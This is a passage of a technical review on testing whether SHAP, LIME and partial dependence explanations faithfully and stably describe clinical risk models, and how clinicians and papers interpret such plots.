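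One reason may be that effects in a Cox model multiply the hazard, so the same effect adds more risk for patients whose risk is already high, even without interaction terms. The model needs an interaction term only when the multiplier differs between patients.

However, an interaction can still matter when including it barely raises the C-index. Suppose only 5% of patients take the drug in the earlier example, with all the predictions the same as before and equal to the true risks. The AUROC is then 0.515 for the full model and 0.508 for the best additive model. The difference is small because most patients don't take the drug. But the interaction matters to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it. For patients on the drug, the full model predicts a risk of 10% with normal kidneys and 30% with impaired kidneys, while the additive model predicts almost the same risk for both groups.

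How much interactions matter therefore depends on the model's purpose. The basic Cox model would work almost as well as the revised one for deciding which of 220,000 people to invite to a falls clinic, and its SHAP dependence plots are easy to read because it is additive. When a decision affects a small group, such as patients with impaired kidneys who take a particular drug, developers need to compare predicted and observed risks within that group, because the C-index mostly reflects how well the model ranks everyone else.

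## Checks that an explanation reflects the model

An analyst with the fitted model can test for most of the faults described so far, usually with little extra code. One test is not enough, because a plot that describes the model correctly can still leave out much of what it does, and may look quite different after retraining.

### Does the plot follow this model?

The quickest check is to add a patient's SHAP values to the average prediction over the background data. The sum should equal the model's prediction, and exact methods should leave no gap beyond rounding error.

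A larger gap often means that the values and the prediction are on different scales. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, warn that TreeSHAP explains the probability for tree classifiers built with the scikit-learn package, so the sums won't match the prediction if the analyst assumes log-odds.

An explanation can pass this check and still divide the credit wrongly. For example, swapping the SHAP values of insulin and the diabetes code for every patient would leave the totals correct. Kernel SHAP passes automatically because it fits the values under the constraint that they add up (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 2026), but the individual values can still be imprecise if it samples few coalitions.

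A second check tests the explanation on a feature that the model cannot use. The analyst adds a column to the records and wraps the model in a function that discards the column before predicting. The column's partial dependence should be flat, and its interventional SHAP values should be zero apart from sampling error. Its conditional SHAP values, however, can be nonzero.

This check needs a small change for TreeSHAP, which gives zero to any column that no tree uses, whichever setting the analyst chose. To find out which setting the software used, the analyst can run TreeSHAP on the small tree from the insulin example, the one that splits on the diabetes code first but predicts from insulin alone. For a patient with both features, the code should get 0 points with the interventional setting and 6 with the original one.

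A model can be biased even when a sensitive feature has an attribution of zero. Ter-Minassian and colleagues prove that a zero attribution is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing only the sensitive feature would not change any patient's prediction. A zero may not be sufficient because the background data may lack variety in the feature, and other features may carry the same information.

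An analyst can test the plot against the model more directly by changing one feature in real patients' data to a value that similar patients have and rerunning the model. The analyst then compares the change in the prediction with the change the plot implies. If these are the patients used to compute the partial dependence curve, the average change should by definition match the curve exactly. A mismatch suggests a problem in the software, such as a shortcut that averages over the training data instead.

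The change in a feature's SHAP value matches the change in the prediction exactly only for additive models. In the two-feature model, changing the age entry moves the SHAP value of age by 17.5 points and the prediction by 20 for patients with high blood pressure. For the other patients, the SHAP value moves by 12.5 points and the prediction by 10. Such differences in size are normal, but if the two changes differ in direction, as in the angina example, readers should not use the plot to judge what a change in that feature would do. Günther and colleagues' envelope displays this comparison for a group of similar patients. Every version of the check covers only the patients and changes that the analyst tried.

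A related test removes a patient's features in order of importance and measures how quickly the prediction becomes uncertain. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used this test and several other measures to compare eight definitions of Shapley values. Replacing removed features with zeros gave the best result on this test, but no definition did best on every measure, so a good score on one measure is weak evidence that an explanation reflects the model. In a clinical model, replacing creatinine with zero would also produce a physiologically impossible patient.

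### Breaking the model on purpose

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for methods that highlight the parts of an image a neural network responds to. Each test deliberately damages the model and checks whether the explanation changes.

In one check, the analyst shuffles the outcomes among the training patients, retrains the model and redraws the plot. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, says the new explanation should have little in common with the original. It suggests measuring the similarity with a correlation or Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

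For a risk model, the sizes of the SHAP values matter as well as their order. A well-tuned model trained on shuffled outcomes predicts almost the same risk for everyone, so its SHAP values shrink towards zero. An overfitted model can still produce large values, especially for features that trees can split at many cut-offs. Creatinine has many possible cut-offs and a yes-or-no diagnosis has only one, so creatinine may rank high even when there is nothing to learn. Shuffling the outcomes and retraining about 20 times shows how large each feature's mean absolute SHAP value can get from noise alone. If a feature's value in the real model doesn't exceed that range, the analyst has no good reason to interpret it.

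The other test randomises the trained model. For a neural network, the analyst replaces the weights with random numbers, one layer after another. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) did this with several image models and a network that predicts wine quality from a table of measurements. Methods that work by removing features, including Shapley values, reliably passed. The paper also compared two explanations of the original model to show how much they vary through sampling alone. Trees have no layers, but shuffling the values among their leaves would serve the same purpose.

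SHAP is almost certain to pass this test because it computes its values from the model's outputs. The test mainly catches mistakes, such as running SHAP on an old saved version of the model. A pass does not show that the plot is accurate in detail.

A failed check can also be misleading. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) describes a method that failed when the comparison ignored the signs of the values and passed when it included them. Signs matter for SHAP too, because reversing every effect in a log-odds model would mirror the summary plot but leave the bar chart of mean absolute values unchanged. The analyst should therefore compare the signed values.

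### Planting a known effect

An analyst who simulates data knows the features' true effects in advance. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a study of SHAP and LIME in business research, describes one way to use such data. The analyst generates some features, makes one of them correlate with another, and gives some of them squared or interaction effects of random size. The analyst then adds up the effects to get a score and converts it into a probability. Finally, the analyst trains a model on these data and checks whether the plot shows the effects used to generate them.

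In this recipe, everyone with a probability above 50% has the event. Drawing each simulated patient's outcome at random using their own probability, as Selbæk and Hammer do, is more realistic for clinical work. Keeping the real patients' features and simulating only the outcomes also helps, because it preserves the correlations between features.

If the plot doesn't show an effect planted in the training data, either the plot misrepresents the model or the model failed to learn the effect. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) trained several accurate models on credit data with known Shapley values. The SHAP values differed between the models, sometimes even in their order. Equally accurate models can learn different functions, so this difference doesn't mean the SHAP values were miscalculated. Changing each model's inputs would show which explanation applies to it.

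A readable model's exact importances are known, so explanations of it can be checked against them. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applied Kernel SHAP to such a model. Kendall's tau between the estimated and exact rankings was 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500. This means that about 86% and 94% of feature pairs, respectively, were in the right order. For LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each patient, tau stayed near 0.63 however many samples it used. On average, about six of LIME's top ten features were correct.

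The same study ran TreeSHAP on an XGBoost model and compared the resulting importances with those of the readable model. Tau levelled off at 0.884 even with 10,000 samples. The gap between tau and 1 may partly reflect a real difference between the two models, so it doesn't measure TreeSHAP's error.

Planted effects also help find programming errors. Selbæk and Hammer found that the standard LIME software stores its coefficients twice in some settings, once with the signs reversed, so reading the wrong copy reverses the direction of every effect. They now run an automatic test on a model whose output is known to rise with one feature. The same test works for a SHAP summary plot, where the red dots for that feature should be on the right. Passing shows that the software works in a known setting, but data from real patients may contain correlations or interactions that the simulation left out.

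### How much of the model does the plot carry?

A plot can be correct about each feature and still miss much of what the model does. Selbæk and Hammer measure how much is missing by rebuilding the model's predictions from the plots alone. They read each feature's effect off its curve and add the effects up:

rebuilt prediction = average prediction + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + …

Here cⱼ is the curve for feature j, shifted so that its average over the patients is zero. For SHAP, they first turn the dependence plot into a curve by dividing the patients into 20 groups by feature value and averaging the SHAP values in each group. They then compare the rebuilt predictions with the model's own predictions for patients held out from training:

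R² = 1 − Σ (model's prediction − rebuilt prediction)² / Σ (model's prediction − average prediction)²

An R² of 1 means the curves reproduce the model's predictions exactly. An R² of 0 means they do no better than giving everyone the average prediction, and a negative R² means they do worse.

In the two-feature model, predictions rebuilt from the partial dependence curves are 7.5%, 22.5% and 37.5% for patients with neither, one or both features. The model predicts 10%, 20% and 40%, so R² is 0.95. For the drug whose effect depends on kidney function, R² is only 0.5, because the curves miss the interaction.

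Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets of 270 to 8,192 records, including data on breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease. They trained a random forest, a gradient boosting model, a neural network and a support vector machine on each dataset, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The table gives the average R².

| Method | Original curves | Shuffled curves | Rescaled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
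| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 | 0.82 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.71 | −0.74 | 0.81 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | −0.65 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 | 0.76 |

Shuffling keeps each curve's heights but assigns them to the wrong feature values. The scores below zero show that the measure depends on which height goes with which value, and that a wrong curve can be worse than no curve. SHAP scored 0.096 higher than partial dependence (p = 0.019 after correction for multiple comparisons) and was ahead on 12 of the 13 datasets. The study found no clear difference between partial dependence and accumulated local effects.

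For the last column, Selbæk and Hammer multiplied each curve by a number chosen to make the rebuilt predictions as accurate as possible. This shrank SHAP's lead over partial dependence to about 0.02. Much of the original gap therefore came from partial dependence curves being too steep or too flat, rather than having the wrong shape.

#### Why correlation decides the order

Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of a model, so SHAP can at most equal it. In five simulations with independent features, SHAP scored slightly lower every time, by 0.005 on average.

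The insulin example shows that correlation can reverse the order of the two methods. In the version where the model predicts 50% for the four patients with insulin but no diabetes code, the partial dependence curve for insulin relies heavily on that rare combination, so the rebuilt prediction for the 16 patients with both features is 40.4% instead of 30%. Interventional SHAP also uses the combination, but averaging its values over patients who take insulin gives the common cases more weight, and its rebuilt prediction for the same 16 patients is 33.2%. Overall, R² is 0.93 for SHAP and 0.79 for partial dependence.

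Padmanabhan and colleagues advise clinicians to use partial dependence, not SHAP, to show the general relationship between a feature and the predicted risk. This is sound advice when the alternative is a SHAP summary plot, and a partial dependence curve has a simpler meaning. But when features are correlated, as they usually are in patient records, a curve through the SHAP dependence plot may better describe the model's predictions for real patients. A careful analyst would draw both and investigate any feature for which the two curves differ.

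Rescaling can also show whether correlation between features is a problem. With independent features, it improved R² by at most 0.4% for three of the four model types and made it slightly worse for random forests. With correlations of 0.3, rescaling improved R² for partial dependence by 1% to 2%. At 0.85, the gain was 4% for random forests but 59% for neural networks. A large gain therefore suggests that the curves may be unreliable, but analysts cannot compare the size of the gain between model types.

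#### What a high score leaves open

The test did not distinguish interventional SHAP from the original TreeSHAP, which Selbæk and Hammer call conditional, as the two methods' scores differed by less than 0.001. But the methods are not interchangeable, because a plot can reproduce predictions well while attributing them to the wrong feature. In the insulin example with a model that ignores the diabetes code, curves from conditional SHAP have an R² of 0.94 even though the code gets 6 points for every patient who has it. Adding a feature that the model cannot use would reveal this error.

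Curves can also score well without any explanation method. As a control, Selbæk and Hammer grouped patients by each feature's value and plotted the model's average prediction in each group. After rescaling, these curves reached an R² of 0.78, only slightly below SHAP's 0.82.

A low score may mean either that the curves are poor or that the model relies on interactions that no set of single-feature curves can show. Accuracy doesn't reveal which models are easy to summarise. *φ-Table* (2025) approximated each model with a linear formula in its five most important features by SHAP. On bicycle rental data, a gradient boosting model predicted the outcome well, but its formula matched the model poorly. A support vector machine predicted less well but was easier to summarise.

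The study's choice of data also matters for clinical use. Selbæk and Hammer left out datasets made up mostly of yes-or-no features, which are common in hospital records, because the methods can differ little on a curve with only two points. They also dropped one dataset where partial dependence failed so badly with one model that the result dominated the averages. Including it would have increased SHAP's lead.

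Selbæk and Hammer also scored the rebuilt predictions against the recorded outcomes. The original models had an average AUROC of 0.917, and the predictions rebuilt from SHAP curves had 0.895. They take this as support for combining complex models with explanations. But an additive model trained directly on the outcomes reached 0.900, and its curves describe it completely. Unless the original models' 0.017 advantage matters to patients, these results are a reason to use the additive model instead.

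#### Testing the quality measures

Researchers have proposed many other measures of the quality of an explanation. Selbæk and Hammer tested five of them and their own by damaging explanations on purpose. They added noise to the curves in three steps, then shuffled them, and recorded how often the intact version scored better on each measure, which would happen half the time by chance.

Faithfulness correlation, which checks whether the prediction changes as expected when groups of features are replaced by their averages, was right 98% of the time. The paper's own measure was right 97% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Infidelity, which makes small random changes to the inputs, usually detected added noise but gave shuffled curves better scores than intact ones in about two-thirds of cases. Complexity and sparseness, which give better scores to explanations that concentrate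 on a few features, favored the damaged version about two-thirds of the time. Noise tends to inflate a few features by chance, which makes an explanation look simpler.

The experiment slightly favours their own measure, which works on curves, because they damaged curves to run the test. Complexity and sparseness were also never meant to measure accuracy. Still, a good sparseness score is no evidence that a paper's plot is right. Even accurate explanations may not help readers, since Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that standard quality scores poorly predicted how clear analysts found an explanation.

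### Is the pattern a property of one fit?

A plot can accurately describe a model and still show a pattern that would disappear if the developers retrained the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that correlated features make this unavoidable. Suppose two training runs produce equally good models, one relying more on systolic blood pressure and the other more on diastolic. A ranking of the two features can stay the same across both runs only if it is wrong about one of the models or declares a tie.

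When two features are interchangeable, either is equally likely to rank higher. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Gradient boosting is especially prone to this because whichever feature the first tree happens to use absorbs much of the information the two share. In Caraker and colleagues' simplified analysis, that feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.9, that is about five times as much, although their experiments suggest a smaller factor in practice. In random forests, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

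To check for this, the analyst trains at least five models with different random seeds and compares each pair of features. With M models, the test statistic is

Z = mean difference in importance / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

If Z is between −1.96 and 1.96, the order of the two features is too unstable to interpret. For example, if one feature leads by 0.2 points on average over 25 models and the standard deviation is 1 point, Z is 1, so the plot should show a tie.

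Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importances over 25 or more models, which reduces reversals to below 1%. These averages describe the whole collection of models, however, so a hospital that installs only one of them still needs that model's own plot.

#### Resampling the patients

Retraining with a new seed changes the model only if training involves a random step. With XGBoost's default settings, every tree uses all the patients and features, so the models can come out identical, and agreement between their plots is then uninformative. A stronger test is to retrain the model on bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the training set and equal to it in size, and redraw the plot each time.

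*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) shows how much SHAP rankings can differ between the models in an ensemble trained on data from the Framingham heart study. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one model but ranked at the bottom in some of the others. Depending on which model's SHAP plot they saw, a reader could have concluded that blood pressure was the most important influence on predicted risk or that it was irrelevant.

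A small study of children with pneumonia, *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, set cut-offs for feature stability in advance. It drew 100 bootstrap samples from 165 training patients. A feature counted as stable if it was in the top ten in at least 90% of the samples, kept the same direction in at least 85%, and had a mean absolute SHAP value that varied by less than 30%. All five leading features met all three cut-offs.

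Cut-offs like these are more informative than a general statement that the ranking was robust. But the study describes computing SHAP values in each bootstrap sample and doesn't mention retraining the model. If the same model was used throughout, the result shows only that the plot depends little on which children it includes. Even with retraining, every sample comes from the same 165 children and repeats any bias in how the hospital selected or treated them.

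#### Changing the background patients

SHAP values can also vary with the sample of background patients, even when the model stays fixed. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this for a neural network that predicts death in intensive care. The study used 44,918 admissions and drew 100 background samples of each size from 100 to 1,000 patients.

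Yuan and colleagues divided each feature ranking into quarters and compared which features appeared in each quarter, with 1 meaning complete agreement. Average agreement rose from 0.87 with 100 background patients to 0.92 with 1,000. The second quarter was the least stable, with agreement rising from 0.79 to 0.86. The exact order kept changing even with 1,000 patients. Readers can therefore trust the top and bottom of a SHAP summary plot more than its middle. Computing time rises in proportion to the number of background patients, so they suggest timing a run with 100 first and then using as many as the available time allows.

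Explanations of single patients vary more than summary plots, which average over many people. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained models with different seeds and, separately, changed the background sample. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, while changing the background sample caused more on large ones. For one neural network trained on 45,000 credit records, two runs with different samples of 100 background records disagreed about a person's most important feature 43% of the time. The most important feature was much more stable on a dataset of 392 diabetes records.

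*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tested whether sampling error could explain why one feature ranked above another. In some of its tests, it could not confirm even the top feature's rank at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the people.

SHAP values can agree between runs and still be wrong. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random background sample with a few typical records found by a clustering algorithm. The resulting values hardly varied between runs, but for the credit data they were three to eight times further from the values based on the full training data than the values from random samples were.

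The mix of patients in the background matters as well as the number. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) compares backgrounds in which 8.8% of patients died, as in the hospital's records, with backgrounds in which half did. Each mix suits a different question, so an analyst should choose the one that fits the clinical question, not the one that gives the most stable plot.

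#### Comparing equally accurate models

Different algorithms can predict equally well while using features differently. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained four types of model on 1,500 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. The models had similar accuracy and the same top three features in their summary plots, but the order of the other seven varied. Body mass index was third in a gradient boosting model, seventh in a support vector machine, and last in a decision tree and a logistic regression.

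The test set had only about 300 people, so small differences in accuracy between these models would be hard to detect. Even so, the rank of body mass index depended on the algorithm. The problem can be worse with thousands of features. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes earlier work on cancer data in which different types of model reached similar accuracy with substantially different top genes.

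An analyst can check a partial dependence curve by comparing it with the curves of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages these curves and adds a band showing how much they differ. In an example on the energy efficiency of buildings, 90% of the best model's curve lay inside the band, so choosing that model made little difference. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) applies the same approach to more than 34,000 scores from a mental health questionnaire. If the band is wide, a developer should not present one model's curve as a finding about the disease. A narrow band does not rule out confounding, because all the models may have learned the same confounding from the same records.

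#### Comparing hospitals

Data from another hospital can test more than resampling can, but only if the comparison uses the outcomes recorded there. *Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke* (2026) compared the mean absolute SHAP values of 17 features in a stroke warning model between two American hospital datasets. The rank correlation was 0.865, which shows that the model used its features in much the same way for both groups of patients.

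A similar SHAP ranking in both places doesn't show that the features predicted strokes equally well in each, because SHAP values are calculated without the recorded outcomes. *A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients* overlooks this. In 639 patients from other sites, the SHAP ranking was "remarkably stable", and how wide patients could open their mouths before treatment remained the top-ranked feature. The study treated this as a strong sign that the feature generalises and described the injected material as a "modifiable and predictable driver" of success.

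To test whether an association holds at a new site, an analyst can compare predicted and observed outcomes there for patients with high and low values of the feature, or train a new model on that site's data and compare its plot with the original. A pattern that appears in both plots may still not be causal. For example, doctors at both sites may give a treatment to sicker patients.

### Is a medicine a proxy?

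If a medicine ranks high, the analyst can refit the model without it, and again with the diagnosis it treats included. The first diabetes example, in which half the patients with diabetes take insulin and insulin has no effect on the kidneys, shows what to expect.

| Features in the model | Effect of insulin on the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | +17.8 points | 0.566 |
| Insulin and diabetes | 0 | 0.633 |
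| Diabetes | Not in the model | 0.633 |

Comparing the refits shows that insulin was only a proxy for the diagnosis. Removing insulin from the first model would leave it with no information and an AUROC of 0.5, but removing it from the second does not lower the AUROC. The first result alone might suggest that insulin matters in itself.

Real results are rarely this clear. In the version of the example where doctors prescribe insulin mainly for severe diabetes, insulin still adds 12 points after the diagnosis is in the model, and removing insulin lowers the AUROC from 0.638 to 0.633. The refit cannot show whether the remaining 12 points come from unrecorded severity or from harm caused by insulin.

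Because the diagnosis and the medicine entry are correlated, a model that includes both may split the credit between them differently depending on the random seed. The analyst should therefore refit each version of the model several times and check both the SHAP ranking and how predictions change when only the medicine entry changes.

Repeated fits also show whether a change in accuracy is larger than chance variation. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) trained each version of a model that predicts death in intensive care with five random seeds. Adding ECG measurements to the other records brought no reliable improvement, and the largest gain compatible with the data was about the size of the variation between seeds. The explanation was consistent with this result, since the highest-ranked ECG measurement came 106th out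 of 1,827 inputs.

New features can also improve a model without displacing the old ones. *Nonlinear Association of Length of Stay with In-Hospital Mortality* compared two models that predict death among hospital patients with Alzheimer's disease. One used only information from admission, and the other added details of the hospital stay. The AUROC rose from 0.780 to 0.828, and length of stay and the number of procedures became prominent in the SHAP ranking. Sepsis and the number of diagnoses stayed near the top, so they were not just proxies for the new features. Similarly, if a medicine stays high in the ranking after the diagnosis is added, it provides information beyond the diagnosis, though that information may still be about severity.

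People can also manipulate explanations. Sarpong and Commey note that it is possible to produce almost any pattern of attributions while barely changing the predictions. When much depends on whether an explanation reflects the model, someone other than the developer should run the checks on the model itself.

| Check | Question | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the SHAP values | Do they account for the whole prediction? | Whether the right features get the credit |
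| Add a feature the model cannot use | Does it get zero? | Whether other features carry the same information |
| Change real patients' inputs | Does the prediction move as the plot implies? | Patients and changes not tried |
| Shuffle the outcomes or randomise the model | Does the plot change with the model? | Whether the plot is accurate in detail |
| Plant a known effect | Does the plot recover it? | Whether real data resemble the simulation |
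| Rebuild the predictions from the curves | How much of the model do the curves carry? | Interactions, and credit given to the wrong feature |
| Change seeds, patients, background or algorithm | Would another analysis show the same pattern? | Biases that all the versions share |
| Compare hospitals | Does the model use its features in the same way? | Whether outcomes there follow the pattern |
| Refit without the medicine and with the diagnosis | Is the medicine standing in for the disease? | Unrecorded severity and the drug's real effect |

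## How readers interpret the plots, and what reporting rules require

Readers can still misinterpret a plot that passes all of these checks. Studies of readers can measure whether people like an explanation, trust the model because of it, understand it, and make better decisions with it. Liking and trust are easy to measure with a questionnaire, and many studies with clinicians measure only those.

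In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use SHAP plots and the plots of a readable additive model, observing 11 and surveying 197. They tended to over-trust the tools, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Most clinicians have less training in these methods, so there is little reason to expect them to do better without help.

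### What clinicians' ratings show

In a pilot study reported in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, ten cardiologists and internal medicine doctors rated global SHAP plots 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness on average. In a 30-minute session, each doctor looked at three anonymised heart cases with several kinds of explanation and rated each kind from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful). Statements about how a changed input would change the predicted risk scored 4.2, and LIME scored 3.1. The doctors largely agreed about the SHAP plots, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

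The doctors agreed that the plots seemed useful, but a rating of 4.5 doesn't show that they read them correctly. They did not have to explain what a plot meant, and the study did not compare their decisions with and without one or include a deliberately wrong plot to see whether they would rate it just as highly. Some of their comments suggest misreading. One was that the SHAP plot highlights "the most important risk drivers", although it shows what drives the model's predictions. Another, about the statements on changed inputs, was "I can tell the patient what to change". Both suggest the mistake that makes these plots risky, which is to assume that whatever changes the model's prediction also changes the patient's risk.

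Ratings of trust have a similar problem. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports increased their trust in a model that detects abnormal heartbeats, and nine said they would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. The reports combined SHAP with text from a language model, so the ratings don't show how much SHAP contributed. More trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it, and to test that, a study would have to include wrong predictions and check whether trust fell. The paper describes the survey as formative feedback, not clinical validation.

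In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated the SHAP explanations on seven questions, with averages from 3.60 to 4.60. The paper warns against taking these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of cardiovascular professionals, one clinician said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". After a brief explanation, most participants described the plot as intuitive. Many liked it because it agreed with their experience. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and said the plot "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another wanted the plot to include normal ranges, which makes sense because SHAP compares each patient with a set of background patients, who may be far from healthy.

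Clinical experts in *CHiRPE* (2026), a study of a model that analyses clinical text, rated the usual SHAP bar plots and heatmaps below every new format they saw. The best-rated format combined plots of symptoms with written summaries. But a summary can describe the plot with a wrong word, such as "causes", and a busy reader may believe that word more readily than they would misread a dot on the plot.

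Frequent use does not prove understanding either. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their work schedules, and that those who looked more often were more satisfied (r = 0.456). Satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look, and the study did not test whether nurses interpreted the rankings correctly.

Explanations don't always increase clinicians' trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations could increase trust, while confusing or demanding ones could have no effect or reduce it. These findings don't show whether the clinicians trusted the right predictions.

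### Whether explanations improve decisions

The 2026 audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured decisions directly. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, they saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of SHAP values with short written reasons. The study randomly varied which of eight definitions of Shapley values produced the chart. Participants then decided whether the case was a risk and reported their confidence and how clear they found the explanation.

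The table gives odds ratios for five of the definitions. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, so 1 means no difference, while those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| How unknown features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the background data (interventional SHAP) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| From the background data, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
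| As expected given the known features (conditional SHAP) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| With each feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

None of the eight definitions reliably improved accuracy, but several made participants more confident. Conditional SHAP raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58% but did not change accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. The concern is reasonable, but higher confidence is only indirect evidence of automation bias. Stronger evidence would be that people followed wrong predictions more often when they saw an explanation.

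The accuracy results are also imprecise. For conditional SHAP, the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.68 to 1.44. If an analyst is right 80% of the time without an explanation, that range corresponds to being right 73% to 85% of the time with one. The study therefore rules out a very large benefit, but the explanations could still improve accuracy by a useful amount.

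It also tested bar charts for single cases, not summary plots, and none of the tasks involved treating a patient. Clinicians with years of experience with a disease may be better at spotting an odd explanation, or they may be more inclined to make up a reason for it.

Developers of clinical models rarely collect this kind of evidence. Mazza and colleagues found that few of the sepsis studies they reviewed linked explanations to treatment decisions, clinicians' behaviour or use on the ward. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* warns that people without training can misinterpret SHAP, and acknowledges that its authors did not evaluate how clinicians understand the output or whether the models affect decisions.

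### How papers word their findings

Readers' mistakes often come from a paper's wording. Sarpong and Commey list three claims from published work: that a feature "caused the prediction", that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value, and that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". They argue that standard attribution methods support none of these claims without strong further assumptions.

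The claim about the underlying phenomenon is the most dangerous in medicine because it treats a fact about the model as a fact about the disease. The claim about one-unit changes is wrong even for the model, as the example with age and blood pressure showed. The claim that a feature caused the prediction is easier to defend, since a model's inputs determine its output. But conditional SHAP can assign a nonzero value to a feature that the model ignores, so this claim also needs a direct test.

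The word "driver" can be accurate when it refers to a model's prediction, but misleading when it refers to a patient's outcome, as in "key drivers of survival". *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a paper on lung cancer, uses it in the first sense when it describes its plots for single patients as highlighting "the key drivers of that individual prediction".

Researchers sometimes warn against interpreting SHAP values causally and then give causal advice. Right after warning that SHAP values are not evidence of causal relationships, Abegaz and Frietze suggest that explainable models may help guide "earlier monitoring or therapeutic optimization strategies". Accurate predictions of who will respond poorly are enough to guide earlier monitoring, but optimising treatment requires knowing how the same patient would do on a different treatment. They call both uses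 exploratory and want external validation first. That validation would test only the predictions, so it could justify earlier monitoring but not a change of treatment.

*A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* first describes explanations of lifestyle-based risk models as "a direct instrument of personalized cancer prevention", because people can change how they eat and exercise. It then warns that changing a feature with a high SHAP value may not reduce the risk, since the feature may be a proxy for something nobody can change. The warning is correct and undermines the earlier causal claim. These examples show that a paper can include both causal advice and caveats, but not how common this is.

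### Whether explanations should be a reason to trust a model

Researchers give several reasons for publishing SHAP plots. *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction* argues that clinicians may find it hard to accept models they cannot interpret. *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting central lymph node metastasis* states that its plots "address the 'black-box' limitation" of machine learning. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* argues that SHAP supports transparency, auditing and communication with patients, but not causal claims.

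Auditing is the strongest of these reasons, because it can reveal faults such as leakage before anyone uses the model, even if doctors would not understand the plot. Acceptance is a weaker reason, because a persuasive plot can also make a bad model more acceptable.

By contrast, researchers at University Medical Center Utrecht argue in *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) that explanations may not give doctors information relevant to their decisions, and that people find it hard not to interpret them causally. A doctor may then trust a model because its explanation fits what they already believe (confirmation bias), or reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. The researchers would base trust on rigorous validation and on impact studies, which test whether using a model improves shared decisions between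 doctors and patients.

The interviews and simulations described earlier make both errors plausible. The clinician who expected NT-proBNP to rank first learned little about the model's accuracy from seeing it there. A doctor shown the simulated kidney disease model might reject it because older patients get lower predictions, although that pattern is correct for the hospital patients it was trained on.

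Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, uses the term "reliabilism" for the view that accuracy matters more than explanation. Its supporters compare models to drugs, which doctors prescribe if trials have shown a benefit, even when they don't fully understand how the drugs work. Grote objects that a model's performance is less likely than a drug's effect to carry over to new settings, because hospitals may label data differently, treat different patients or use different imaging equipment. For example, some models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays did well in testing even though they relied on text markers and the position of patients' shoulders.

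Validation in a new hospital can reveal such a failure, but only after someone has collected the data. An explanation might have revealed it sooner. The Utrecht argument is therefore convincing about what should persuade a clinician to use a model, but developers can still use explanations to look for faults. An impact study that gave some clinicians the prediction alone and others the prediction with a plot could settle part of the dispute.

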